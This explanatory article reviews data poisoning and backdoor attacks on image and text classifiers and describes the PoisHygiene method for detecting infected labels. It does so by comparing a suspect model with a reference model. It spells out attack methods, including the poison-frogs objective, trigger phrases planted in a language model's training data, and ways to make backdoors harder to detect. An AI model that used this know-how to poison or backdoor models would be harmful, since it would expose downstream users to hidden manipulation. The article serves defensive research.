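# Detecting Infected Labels in a Classifier by Finding the Poisoned Part of a Decision Region

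## What is an infected label?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Given a photograph of a road sign, it might output "stop", "speed limit" or "warning". It learns to do this from a training set of labelled examples. In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the classifier gives certain inputs a label the attacker has chosen, but still labels nearly all other inputs correctly. Researchers call the chosen label infected. Anyone who buys or downloads a classifier has reason to ask which of its labels, if any, is infected.

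One way to find out whether a label is infected is to examine the set of all inputs that receive it. If the label is infected, the set contains both inputs that belong there and inputs that are there only because of the poisoning, and a detector can search for the latter. Guo, Wang and Liu (2020) built a detector on this idea in *PoisHygiene*.

### What a classifier computes

Most of the classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which pass an input through layers of arithmetic that use adjustable numbers called weights. The last layer produces a raw score for each label, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. The classifier outputs the label with the highest probability, which is always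 the label with the highest logit.

The table gives invented numbers for a three-label network that an attacker has poisoned. The upper half is for a photograph of an ordinary stop sign, and the lower half is for the same sign with a yellow sticker.

| Photograph | Label | Logit | Probability | Loss | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | stop | 4 | 0.844 | 0.17 | +2 |
| | speed limit | 2 | 0.114 | 2.17 | −2 |
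| | warning | 1 | 0.042 | 3.17 | −3 |
| Stop sign with sticker | stop | 4 | 0.047 | 3.05 | −3 |
| | speed limit | 7 | 0.950 | 0.05 | +3 |
| | warning | 1 | 0.002 | 6.05 | −6 |

Loss measures how badly the network's output fits a particular label. The usual version, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to that label. It is close to 0 when the network is nearly certain of the label and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. A defender can compute the loss for any label, including an incorrect one, such as "speed limit" for an image of a stop sign. The margin of a label is its logit minus the highest logit among the other labels, so the predicted label has a positive margin and every other label has a negative one.

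A label's decision region is the set of all inputs to which the classifier assigns that label. Every possible arrangement of pixels belongs to some region, even grey static that no camera would record. In the example, the sticker moves the photograph from the "stop" region to the "speed limit" region. An unpoisoned classifier for the same task would still have labelled it "stop". The healthy part of a label's region consists of the inputs to which an unpoisoned classifier would also assign that label. The poisoned part exists only because of the poisoning. The stickered stop sign is in the poisoned part of the "speed limit" region.

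### How poisoning changes a classifier

The sticker comes from an experiment by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) in *BadNets*. Their network sorted US traffic signs into the three groups above, using a dataset of 8,612 images. They pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto training images of stop signs, labelled those images "speed limit", and trained the network on the result. It then classified 90.3% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the poisoned images. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

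Training adjusts the weights to lower the total loss over all the examples. The network can lower the loss on the stickered examples by raising the "speed limit" logit whenever a yellow square is present. Ordinary photographs have no yellow square, so this new rule rarely conflicts with the old ones, and the network stays accurate on those photographs. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the network's last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

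The average conceals some damage. Accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, and to 76.3% when the sticker was a picture of a bomb. A buyer with no clean network for comparison cannot know that 82.9% is low. Mistakes on ordinary inputs also don't reliably point to the infected label. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues poisoned a classifier for 43 kinds of traffic sign and found that looking for a skew in its errors consistently failed to expose the attack. The poisoned classifier was 96.51% accurate, compared with 96.83% for its clean counterpart, and gave the attacker's label to 97.40% of the images that carried the trigger.

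In that experiment, between 10% and 20% of the training data was poisoned, but an attack can succeed with much less. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked face recognition with a training set of about 600,000 images. Around 50 poisoned images made the network respond to a pattern in more than 90% of cases, and 5 were enough when the attack only had to work on inputs resembling one particular picture. Text classifiers are vulnerable too. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to sort film reviews into positive and negative. They added the phrase "Tell me seriously." to 0.5% of the negative training reviews and labelled those positive. The attack then worked on the whole test set, and accuracy on ordinary reviews was 90.9% instead of 92%.

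### Poisoning with and without a trigger

These are all backdoor attacks, except Chen and colleagues' single-picture variant, which is a borderline case. A backdoor attack teaches the classifier to respond to a trigger, a pattern that the attacker can add to an input at will. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) describes the attacker's two aims as a high success rate on triggered inputs and preserved performance on clean ones.

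Trigger-free poisoning makes the classifier mislabel chosen inputs exactly as they are. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, did this with a network that told dogs from fish. Suppose the attacker wants one particular photograph of a fish, *t*, to come out as "dog". The attacker takes a photograph of a dog, *b*, and searches for an altered image *x* that makes the following sum as small as possible:

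‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here *f* stands for the features that the network computes just before its final layer. The first term pulls the features of the altered image towards those of the fish. The second keeps its pixels close to those of the original dog, so a person who sees the image will correctly label it "dog", and β sets the balance between the two terms. Retraining then shifts the boundary between the labels until the altered image is on the dog side, and the fish ends up there too because its features are nearly the same.

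The attack succeeded with one poisoned image in all 1,099 trials, and average accuracy dropped by only 0.2 points from 99.5%. But the conditions favored the attacker. Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the final layer, which had more adjustable weights than there were training examples, so it could fit almost any training data. When they retrained every layer of a different network, they needed about 50 poisoned images and succeeded at most 60% of the time. *MetaPoison* (2020) later demonstrated the same kind of attack on networks that the victim trains from scratch.

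The infected label in this example is "dog", the label that the fish wrongly receives. (Shafahi and colleagues call the fish the "target", but most backdoor papers use "target label" for the infected one.) The poisoned part may be tiny here, covering one photograph and whatever lies close to it. It can be larger in other attacks, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes some that redirect a whole subpopulation of inputs. The same taxonomy has a separate category, availability poisoning, for attacks that degrade a model's performance across all inputs. These attacks need no hidden region, and ordinary accuracy checks usually reveal them.

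Attacks also differ in whether the altered training examples are labeled correctly. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker gives them a wrong label, as with the stickered stop signs, and a careful person checking the training set could notice. Clean-label poisoning leaves every label correct, as with the altered dog. An attacker can also create a clean-label backdoor by putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the chosen class, so that the network learns to associate the trigger with that class. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) used a faint wave pattern this way, with the speed-limit-50 sign as the chosen class. The network then classified several other kinds of sign as speed limit 50 when they carried the pattern, and the attack worked most easily on other speed-limit signs.

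NIST regards clean-label attacks as the more realistic threat, because outsiders can often supply examples without controlling how they are labelled. For example, outsiders can submit malware samples, which antivirus tools then label. However, clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples, and the size of the chosen class limits how many there can be. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, that poisoning an entire class in CIFAR-100, an image collection with 100 classes, alters only 1% of the data.

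### Which inputs go to which label

An all-to-one attack redirects triggered inputs from every other class to a single infected label. A one-to-one attack redirects inputs from only one source class, such as stickered stop signs. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, note that ordinary one-to-one attacks cause a good deal of "collateral damage", meaning that the trigger also redirects inputs from classes the attacker didn't intend to affect. An attacker can reduce this by adding stickered images of the other classes, with their correct labels, to the training set. Yang and colleagues found that this made the attack substantially harder to detect.

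A model may also have several infected labels. Gu and colleagues infected every label in a handwritten-digit classifier by training it to read any digit *i* that carried the trigger as *i* + 1. It did so for more than 99% of triggered images. *DeBackdoor* (2025) lists this all-to-all pattern alongside the other two. The pattern is a problem for any detector that looks for a label unlike the others, because all the labels are infected. Wang and colleagues, who were early users of the term "infected label", assumed that most labels in a model are clean.

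They also reserved the term for backdoors and treated mislabelling without a trigger as a different attack. Guo and colleagues widened the term to include any label to which a poisoned classifier wrongly assigns certain inputs because of the poisoning, with or without a trigger. The wider definition suits a search of decision regions because both kinds of attack leave inputs in the wrong region.

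### What the defender wants to know, and has to work with

A defender may want to determine whether a model is poisoned, identify the infected label, or detect incoming poisoned inputs. Searching decision regions serves the first two purposes. These are separate tasks, because a detector can correctly flag a model as poisoned but name the wrong label, which would lead the owner to repair the wrong part of the model.

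How hard it is to detect an infected label depends heavily on what the defender has. A defender with the training data can search it directly for altered examples, but defenders often lack access to it. A US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors concentrated on finished models for this reason, according to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and cannot see how they were trained.

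A defender who has the model's weights can calculate how to change an input to raise a given label's logit, which makes searching a region far more efficient. Without the weights, the defender can only submit inputs and read the outputs. If the model returns a full set of probabilities, the defender can still recover every margin, because the difference between the logarithms of two probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. If the model returns only the winning label, the defender learns which region an input is in but not how deep inside that region it is.

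Many detectors also need a few clean samples, which are correctly labelled inputs from a source the defender trusts. Some need a reference model, a classifier for the same task that the defender believes to be clean. Li and colleagues object that anyone who has a clean model could use it instead of the suspect one. This objection is reasonable when the reference is as good as the suspect. Guo and colleagues use references that are much less accurate, which are not good enough to deploy but which they argue are good enough for comparison.

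### Measures of success

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that receive the infected label, which was 90.3% for the stickered stop signs. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker altered. Abad and colleagues found that researchers most often test rates of 1% and 5%. A reported percentage may refer to only part of the training set. Li and colleagues' 0.5%, for example, is a share of the negative reviews, which is about 0.25% of the training set if the two classes are equally large.

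The false alarm rate is the share of clean cases that the detector wrongly flags. A "case" may be a model or a single label, and the two rates can be very different. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean labels, independently of one another, it will raise at least one false alarm on about 35% of clean models with 43 labels.

Most detectors compute a score and flag any model whose score exceeds a threshold, so the false alarm rate depends on the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. If two poisoned models score 5 and 2, and two clean ones score 3 and 1, the poisoned model scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector reaches 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the score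 tends to rank clean models above poisoned ones. *Universal Litmus Patterns Revealing Backdoor Attacks in CNNs* (2020) reports 0.96 for a detector of poisoned traffic-sign networks. This figure measures how well the detector separates poisoned models from clean ones, but not how many false alarms a particular threshold would produce or whether the detector could name the infected label.

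## Does an infected label's decision region really contain a poisoned part?

An infected label's region has a poisoned part if even one attack succeeds. Guo and colleagues built PoisHygiene on the stronger claim that inputs in the poisoned part have a very small loss for the infected label under the suspect model and a very large loss for it under a clean model. Detection depends on this gap because clean classifiers also disagree with one another about many inputs.

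The definition alone does not guarantee a gap between the infected and clean classifiers' losses. A classifier with ten labels gives its chosen label a probability of at least 1/10, so the loss for that label is at most ln 10, about 2.30. If a clean classifier outputs some other label, it gives the infected label a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss for the infected label is at least ln 2, about 0.69. An input could therefore meet both conditions with a loss of 1.5 under each classifier. Whether real poisoning produces a wide gap has to be measured.

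### The measured gap in loss

Guo and colleagues used three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign). For each, they trained a clean network on part of the clean data, stopping at accuracies of 67%, 71% and 76%. They then retrained the same network on the full dataset with poisoned images mixed in. The resulting suspect models were 99%, 94% and 97% accurate, and the attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time.

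Next they produced 1,000 inputs that the suspect model misclassified as the infected label. They computed the loss for that label under both networks and recorded each network's largest value. The trigger-free attacks were plain mislabelling, the "poison frogs" method, and StingRay, which plants training images whose features collide with those of the images the attacker wants misclassified. They made a similar comparison for three backdoor attacks, including the BadNets patch and Chen and colleagues' faint pattern over the whole image.

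The table shows some of the losses converted back into probabilities by raising e to the power of minus the loss.

| Attack | Images | Loss, suspect model | Probability | Loss, clean model | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StingRay | MNIST | 0.03 | 0.97 | 46.41 | 7 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Poison frogs | MNIST | 0.10 | 0.90 | 39.26 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Mislabelling | Fashion-MNIST | 0.17 | 0.84 | 43.1 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
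| StingRay | GTSRB | 0.30 | 0.74 | 64.34 | 1 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| BadNets | MNIST | 0 | 1.00 | 47 | 4 × 10⁻²¹ |
| BadNets | GTSRB | 0 | 1.00 | 114 | 3 × 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| Chen and colleagues | GTSRB | 0.01 | 0.99 | 97 | 7 × 10⁻⁴³ |

The losses under the suspect model are good evidence. If the largest of 1,000 losses is 0.03, the model assigned the infected label a probability of at least 0.97 for all 1,000 inputs. Even in the weakest setting, the minimum probability is 0.74, so the suspect models chose the infected label by a wide margin.

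The losses under the clean model are much weaker evidence, because the maximum is the wrong value to record here. A maximum of 46.41 shows that the clean network gave one input an extremely small probability of belonging to the infected label, but the other 999 could have had any smaller loss, including one close to 0. The minimum would have shown whether all the losses were high, and the median would have shown whether at least half were. On GTSRB, the clean-model maximum is 64.34 for all three trigger-free attacks, which could mean that one extreme image set the maximum each time, or that someone copied a number.

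The clean network probably kept most of the 1,000 inputs out of the infected label's region, at least if they were ordinary digits. A digit classifier that is 67% accurate mislabels 33% of images, and if it spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong labels, just under 4% of images go to each. The inputs kept out of the region have losses above 0.69, but that bound is far below 46.

A bigger loss also doesn't mean that an input is farther from the healthy part. A large loss nearly equals the highest logit minus the label's logit. Doubling every logit in a network would therefore roughly double a large loss without changing any decision region. The losses of 114 for traffic signs and 47 for digits may reflect only the scale of the two networks' logits.

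The design of the experiment also made a clear result more likely. Each suspect model was trained starting from the weights of the clean network it was compared with, so the healthy parts of the two were more likely to match. A defender who downloads a suspect model will not have the clean network it started from. Guo and colleagues ran into this problem with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. When the reference model had a different architecture, its healthy parts overlapped less with those of the suspect model, and their method mistook the healthy parts that did not overlap for poisoned ones.

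### Which other inputs land in the poisoned part

If the poisoned part held only the attacker's own training images, a search would have almost no chance of finding it. Guo and colleagues give examples that suggest it is larger. They poisoned traffic-sign networks with pictures of airplanes or McDonald's signs, and the networks then gave the infected label, with high confidence, to pictures of the same things from outside the training set. A network with a backdoor triggered by a white square of 4 by 4 pixels also gave the infected label to an unrelated image with the square, an altered image with an altered square, and random noise with the square.

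These are single pictures, not success rates, and there is contrary evidence. *Backdoor Smoothing* (Grosse, Lee and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2019 study of binary neural networks by Baluta and colleagues, which concluded that a trigger works only in combination with images from the training distribution. The two findings may hold for different networks. The disagreement matters to PoisHygiene because its search starts from random noise.

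The airplanes raise a different difficulty, because none of the 43 traffic-sign labels is correct for an airplane. A clean network still has to assign one, but which one is close to arbitrary and may differ between clean networks. Saying that the poisoned network "misclassifies" an airplane can therefore only mean that its label differs from the one a particular clean network assigns.

### Is the region in one piece?

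The word "part" may suggest a piece of the region that is separated from the rest by other labels' regions. A region is connected if a continuous path inside it joins any two of its points. For images, a path is a gradual transformation of one picture into another, and it stays inside the region if the classifier assigns the region's label to every intermediate picture. If the poisoned part were separate, no such path would lead from a stickered stop sign to a genuine speed-limit sign.

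In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) looked for such paths in CaffeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. Their algorithm first tries the straight line between two images with the same label. If the line leaves the region, the algorithm moves the midpoint to the nearest point it can find with that label, then repeats the procedure on each half. They tried 1,000 pairs in each of three settings and found a path every time.

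Two of the settings bear closely on poisoning, because one image in each pair did not look like its label. In one, the researchers slightly altered a photograph of something else until the network gave it the label. In the other, they did the same to a random image. Both kinds of image were still connected to ordinary members of the class. But the regions had complicated shapes. A random blend of two images from the same region stayed in it about 80% of the time, while blends of five or more usually did not.

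In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) also found that images with similar predictions are generally connected, and that the paths are nearly straight in trained networks. They conjecture that this is a geometric effect of having so many dimensions and occurs even before training. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) looked for holes in the regions. They joined four images with the same label into a closed loop and tried to fill the loop with a surface of images that all kept the label. They succeeded with all 6,000 loops in six ImageNet networks. As a control, they ran the procedure on a region with a known hole, and it correctly left the loops around the hole unfilled.

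All these searches check only sampled points along a path or surface, so they could miss a very thin gap. They were also run on ordinary networks. Swaminathan and Akgün cite theory that ties a network's ability to form disconnected regions to its width. The experiments therefore make a disconnected piece unlikely, but they don't rule one out in a poisoned network.

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022) give a more direct argument for backdoors with a fixed patch in *Training with More Confidence*, based on the set of all inputs that carry the patch. If images had only three pixels, with brightnesses *x*, *y* and *z*, every possible image would be a point in a cube. A trigger that sets *z* to 0.6 would move each point straight onto the plane *z* = 0.6. With more pixels, the set of images carrying the patch is still a flat slice through the space of images. They prove that if the attack always succeeds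 and no other pattern triggers the backdoor, this slice is exactly the region that the backdoor creates.

A flat slice has no gaps, and it also contains genuine members of the infected class that happen to carry the patch, so a continuous path connects the poisoned part to the healthy one. For example, a stickered stop sign can be blended gradually into a stickered speed-limit sign. The sticker is the same in both pictures, so every blend carries it, and a perfect backdoor labels them all "speed limit". The second picture is in the healthy part because an unpoisoned classifier would also call it a speed-limit sign. Under these assumptions, the poisoned part cannot be disconnected from the healthy part.

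Real attacks only approximate the ideal. Wang, Ding and colleagues trained small networks on two-dimensional data with five classes and drew their decision regions. The poisoned part was an uneven band rather than the ideal line, though it came closer to the line as they raised the poisoning rate from 7.5% to 15%. Patterns similar to the trigger therefore also work. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a backdoor as a region in a network's internal features that many visibly different patterns can reach.

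The argument from the slice does not cover trigger-free poisoning, which has no shared patch to hold fixed. But no attack can create an island in the space of features that feed a network's final layer. Each logit is a weighted sum of those features plus a constant, so the points where one logit exceeds another all lie on one side of a flat boundary. A label's region is the set of points where its logit exceeds every other, and a straight line between two points in that region never leaves it. Poisoning can move the boundaries but cannot split the region. This does not prove that the region is connected in pixel space, since some points on the line may not correspond to any image.

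The inputs can still form separate groups inside that single region. *MDTD* (Rajabi, Niu and colleagues, 2023) compared the final-layer features of 200 genuine members of an infected class with those of 200 triggered images that received the same label, using six triggers and five image datasets. The two groups mostly formed separate clusters in two-dimensional plots, though images with one nearly invisible trigger were harder to tell from genuine ones on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) found that triggered images from six attacks, including attacks that warp or filter the whole picture, lay close to a plane in a network's internal features, while benign images did not. However, some separation was to be expected because one axis of the plots used only neurons chosen for their importance to the backdoor.

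The network gives the infected label to every point on the straight line between the two clusters of data, whether or not any real image falls there, so the empty space between them is not a decision boundary. Plotting the clusters also required triggered images, which a defender with only the trained model does not have.

### How far triggered inputs lie from the boundary

A small sticker makes only a small change to a picture, so one might expect a stickered stop sign to sit just across the border from the "stop" region. Grosse and colleagues tested this expectation and found the opposite. They added random noise to an image 250 times and counted the labels that came out. If *p*ₖ is the share of noisy copies that receive label *k*, their measure is

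W = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

W is 0 when every copy keeps the same label and rises as the labels become more mixed. If 90% of copies keep the label and 10% switch to one other, W is about 0.33.

Noise changed the output much less around images with a working trigger than around clean ones, an effect called "backdoor smoothing". A pattern that the network had not trained on had no such effect. The trigger worked better when the output was smoother, with a correlation of −0.77 between W and the backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10. A test based on W distinguished batches with a working trigger from batches without one, with an AUROC of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST. The CIFAR-10 networks were deliberately undertrained, to about 60% accuracy on clean images, which may have made their output around clean images unusually sensitive to noise.

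Rajabi and colleagues expressed much the same property as a distance. An input's certified radius is the radius of the largest ball around it in which the label never changes, and they estimated it by adding noise. These are some of their average radii, each for 200 images.

| Images | Clean | White square | Blended picture | Nearly invisible trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 0.875 | 0.308 | 0.648 |
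| GTSRB | 0.308 | 0.663 | 0.749 | 0.239 |
| Flowers102 | 0.038 | 0.189 | 0.634 | 0.269 |

Across five collections and six triggers, the triggered images had the larger average radius in 29 of 30 comparisons. The exception was the nearly invisible trigger on traffic signs. Several other averages are exactly 0.893 with almost no spread, which is probably the highest value the estimate could return. The white square did poorly on Flowers102, a collection of flower photographs, and a distance-based detector caught few of the images that carried it. Rajabi and colleagues suggest that white flowers may be the reason.

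An image can be one small sticker away from the "stop" region and still be deep inside "speed limit". With pixel values from 0 to 1, a white square of 4 by 4 pixels can move a colour image by a distance of up to √48, or about 6.9, which leaves ample room for a ball of radius 0.9. Random noise also spreads its changes over the whole picture, so it hardly ever removes a sticker.

A backdoor can bring the decision boundary closer to clean images. *Odyssey* (2020) reports the average distance from clean images to the nearest boundary in a collection of more than 3,400 clean and backdoored models. For digits, it was 1.06 in clean models and 0.85 in models with an all-to-one backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the difference was much smaller, 0.92 against 0.89, and the distance rose to 0.97 when each class had its own infected label. *Model X-ray* (2024) describes a similar effect in flat cross-sections of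 the input space, where the infected label's area grows and the areas around clean images shrink.

But depth does not prove poisoning. Grosse and colleagues also added to images the patterns that the Neural Cleanse detector had constructed for each label, including labels of clean networks. The output was as smooth as around a real trigger, and their test flagged every one. A clean network therefore also has deep areas in its decision regions that ordinary members of the class do not occupy but a suitable pattern can reach. None of these studies of depth included trigger-free poisoning, where the captured inputs may lie much closer to a boundary.

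### A part defined by comparison

The evidence does not support the idea that the poisoned part is a separate island in the decision region. Only comparison with a clean classifier distinguishes it from the rest of the region. Guo and colleagues in effect accept this when they call it "difficult (if not impossible)" to separate the two parts directly, citing Fawzi and colleagues, and use a clean model as a stand-in for the healthy part.

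What counts as poisoned therefore depends on which clean classifier is used for comparison. Suppose a clean digit classifier is 99% accurate and is compared with a reference that is 67% accurate, like the one in the MNIST experiment. On at least 32% of test images, the first must be right and the second wrong. Read literally, the definition would put all those images in the "poisoned parts" of an unpoisoned model. PoisHygiene excludes many of them by also requiring a large loss under the reference, so it matters that we can learn so little about typical inputs from the recorded losses.

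The ideal reference would be the same network trained the same way on the same data, but without the poison. Only someone who has the training data and knows which examples the attacker altered could build it, and that person would not need to search for the infected label.

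## How can a detector reach the poisoned part without any poisoned data?

PoisHygiene constructs its own test images. The defender has the suspect model's weights but none of the attacker's examples, and doesn't know whether there is a trigger or what it looks like. For each label, the method starts from random noise and gradually changes the pixels to find an image that the suspect model confidently assigns to the label and a clean reference model confidently does not. Guo and colleagues compare this to Ernest Rutherford's probing of the atom by firing particles at it.

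### The ideal objective and its substitute

Let *x* be an image and *y* the label under inspection. Ideally, the search would make the following quantity as small as possible:

L_P(x, y) − λ · L_H(x, y)

L_P is the loss for *y* according to the poisoned part alone, and L_H is the loss according to the healthy part alone. The positive number λ sets their relative weight. An image with a small L_P and a large L_H lies inside the poisoned part and outside the healthy one.

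Nobody can compute either term. A network gives each label a single probability, which does not reveal why the input received it. A loss of 0.05 for "speed limit" could come from a genuine speed-limit sign or from a stickered stop sign. Guo and colleagues therefore substitute two losses that a defender can compute:

L_T(x, y) − λ · L_Th(x, y)

Here T is the suspect model and Th is the reference model. The first term is the suspect model's loss for *y* (the "suspect loss"), and L_Th is the reference model's loss for *y* (the "reference loss"). The substitution assumes that the healthy parts of the two models largely coincide. If they do, an image with a small suspect loss and a large reference loss is probably in the poisoned part.

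With the weights of both models, the defender can calculate the gradient of this objective, which shows how a slight change in each pixel would affect it. The search moves every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the objective, recalculates the gradient and repeats. A change that makes the image look more like a genuine speed-limit sign, such as drawing part of a digit, lowers both losses, so its effects on the two terms roughly cancel. Adding a yellow patch lowers only the suspect model's loss, so the objective falls. The search therefore tends to add features that only the suspect model associates with the label, even though the defender doesn't know what they are.

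### From noise to an accepted image

PoisHygiene starts from an image whose pixel values are drawn from a Gaussian distribution. It first moves the image away from the label by adding 0.01 times the gradient of the suspect loss at each step, until the loss exceeds 3. The suspect model then gives the label a probability below e⁻³, or about 0.05.

Without this push, some images could pass the final test almost at once. A classifier may give nearly all random noise the same label. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues prove in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* that a sufficiently smooth network has almost constant output over most images made of random pixels. Suppose a clean suspect model labels noise "warning" while the reference labels it "stop". The starting images might then have a small suspect loss and a large reference loss for "warning", although nobody has poisoned that label.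 The push moves the image out of this area, but the two models still disagree about noise, so the next stage could lead the image back there.

PoisHygiene then lowers the combined objective, again in small steps. It accepts the image as soon as two conditions hold:

- The suspect loss is at most 0.2, so the suspect model gives the label a probability of at least 0.82.
- The reference loss is at least half of its attainable maximum.

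If the image has not met both conditions after a set number of steps, PoisHygiene rejects it.

An image is accepted only if its loss on the reference model is very high. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, but a particular network has a maximum loss when pixel values must stay within a fixed range. If that maximum were 46, close to the values Guo and colleagues recorded for digits, an accepted image would need a reference loss of 23. The reference model would then give the label a probability of about one in ten billion. This high threshold helps exclude the many inputs on which two clean models disagree only mildly.

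λ, which balances the two losses, needs to be chosen carefully. The suspect loss cannot fall below 0, but the reference loss can grow large. If λ is too large, the search could keep lowering the objective by raising the reference loss alone, and the image might never enter the suspect model's region for the label. If λ is too small, the search could settle on an ordinary member of the class.

The suspect loss also has less effect as the search succeeds. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the label's own logit is *p* − 1, where *p* is the label's probability, so its size falls from 0.95 when *p* is 0.05 to 0.18 when *p* is 0.82. The reference term keeps almost its full effect because the reference's probability for the label is close to 0 by then.

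Guo and colleagues set λ by running a separate search of 1,000 steps that raises both losses together, by maximising L_T + λ · L_Th. They adjust λ so that L_T equals λ · L_Th at the end. If the suspect loss reached 10 and the reference loss reached 20, λ would be 0.5. This rule is meant to make the two losses change at about the same rate during the search, which they report works best for detection. It also corrects for the scale of the reference's logits, so doubling them would roughly halve λ.

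### An invented example

Suppose an attacker has infected "speed limit" in a traffic-sign model and left "warning" clean. The reference loss can reach 20, so the threshold is 10, and λ is 0.5. The table follows one image for each label.

| Label | Stage | Suspect loss | Probability | Reference loss | Probability | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Random noise | 1.2 | 0.301 | 1.0 | 0.368 | 0.70 |
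| | After the push | 3.1 | 0.045 | 1.8 | 0.165 | 2.20 |
| | During the descent | 0.9 | 0.407 | 6.5 | 0.002 | −2.35 |
| | End | 0.1 | 0.905 | 12.0 | 0.000006 | −5.90 |
| Warning | Random noise | 0.9 | 0.407 | 1.1 | 0.333 | 0.35 |
| | After the push | 3.1 | 0.045 | 2.9 | 0.055 | 1.65 |
| | End | 5.0 | 0.007 | 13.0 | 0.000002 | −1.50 |

The "speed limit" image passes, with a suspect loss below 0.2 and a reference loss above 10. The "warning" image fails because both models recognise warning signs by similar features, so changes that raise the reference loss also raise the suspect loss. An ordinary warning sign, with losses of 0.1 and 0.4, would have an objective of −0.1, which is higher than −1.5, so the descent is unlikely to end there. Guo and colleagues plot the same pattern for a clean traffic-sign label, where both losses were large at the end of the search.

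### From accepted images to a verdict

A single accepted image is weak evidence, since any two networks disagree somewhere. PoisHygiene repeats the search from 100 random starting images for each label and flags the label if more than half of the resulting images pass. If 93 images passed for "speed limit" in the invented example and 4 for "warning", it would flag only "speed limit". A model with 43 labels requires 4,300 searches, although Guo and colleagues report that ten images per label were usually enough.

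The rule tests each label separately, so unlike a detector that searches for a single outlier label, it can flag several labels in the same model, or all of them.

Running more searches reduces errors due to chance, but not errors due to an unsuitable reference. Suppose that images for a clean label pass 30% of the time. The probability that more than half pass is then about 5% with ten images and about one in 100,000 with 100. But all the searches for a label use the same two models. If the reference strongly rejects some genuine members of the class, every search can end among them, and running more searches will not correct the error.

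The defender also learns little about the attack from an accepted image, which doesn't have to contain the trigger or resemble anything in the attacker's training data. The image shows that two models disagree strongly, and the defender has to infer from the number of such images that poisoning is the cause.

### What the reference model has to be

Guo and colleagues give a minimum accuracy for the reference and estimate how much clean data a defender would need to train one. The last column is for a network that the defender first trains on a different image collection.

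| Images | Minimum accuracy | Clean data needed | With pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60% | 1.5% of the dataset | not given |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70% | 27% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73% | 40% | 26% |
| GTSRB | 76% | 30% | 22% |

An inaccurate reference can be good enough because it only has to avoid giving genuine members of the class an extremely low probability. If it gives a genuine 7 a probability of 0.2 of being a 7, it may well choose the wrong digit, but the loss is only 1.6, far below the threshold of 23 in the earlier calculation.

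The detector needs only about 900 training images for digits, but for CIFAR-10 it needs 40% of the training set, or 20,000 labelled photographs. Guo and colleagues point out that semi-supervised training, which also learns from unlabelled images, can exceed 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 labels. Their infected CIFAR-10 models were only 90% to 93% accurate. This makes it hard to answer Li and colleagues' objection that the defender could simply use the clean model.

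In the basic method, the reference also has the same architecture as the suspect model. This should help their healthy parts coincide, but it does not make them identical. Somepalli and colleagues measured the overlap between clean networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. They compared two networks' labels at 2,500 points on the plane through three training images, and repeated this for 500 planes. Two copies of ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, agreed at about 84% of the points when trained by the standard method. Two vision transformers agreed at 75%, and two MLPMixers at 67%. Convolutional networks of different designs had similar regions, while the other types differed substantially from them and from each other.

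These averages support the assumption that healthy parts largely overlap. But PoisHygiene searches for the points where the models disagree most rather than sampling at random, so even a small area of strong disagreement could cause a false alarm.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, ran a similar search on clean models to compare them with human vision. They also started from noise and followed gradients to find an image that one digit classifier would recognise as, say, a 7 and another as a 3. They found such an image for every pair of the nine classifiers they tested. When both models were ordinary classifiers trained to map images to labels, the images usually looked meaningless to people. One of these classifiers had also been trained on pictures that were not digits, but it still detected digits in these meaningless-looking images.

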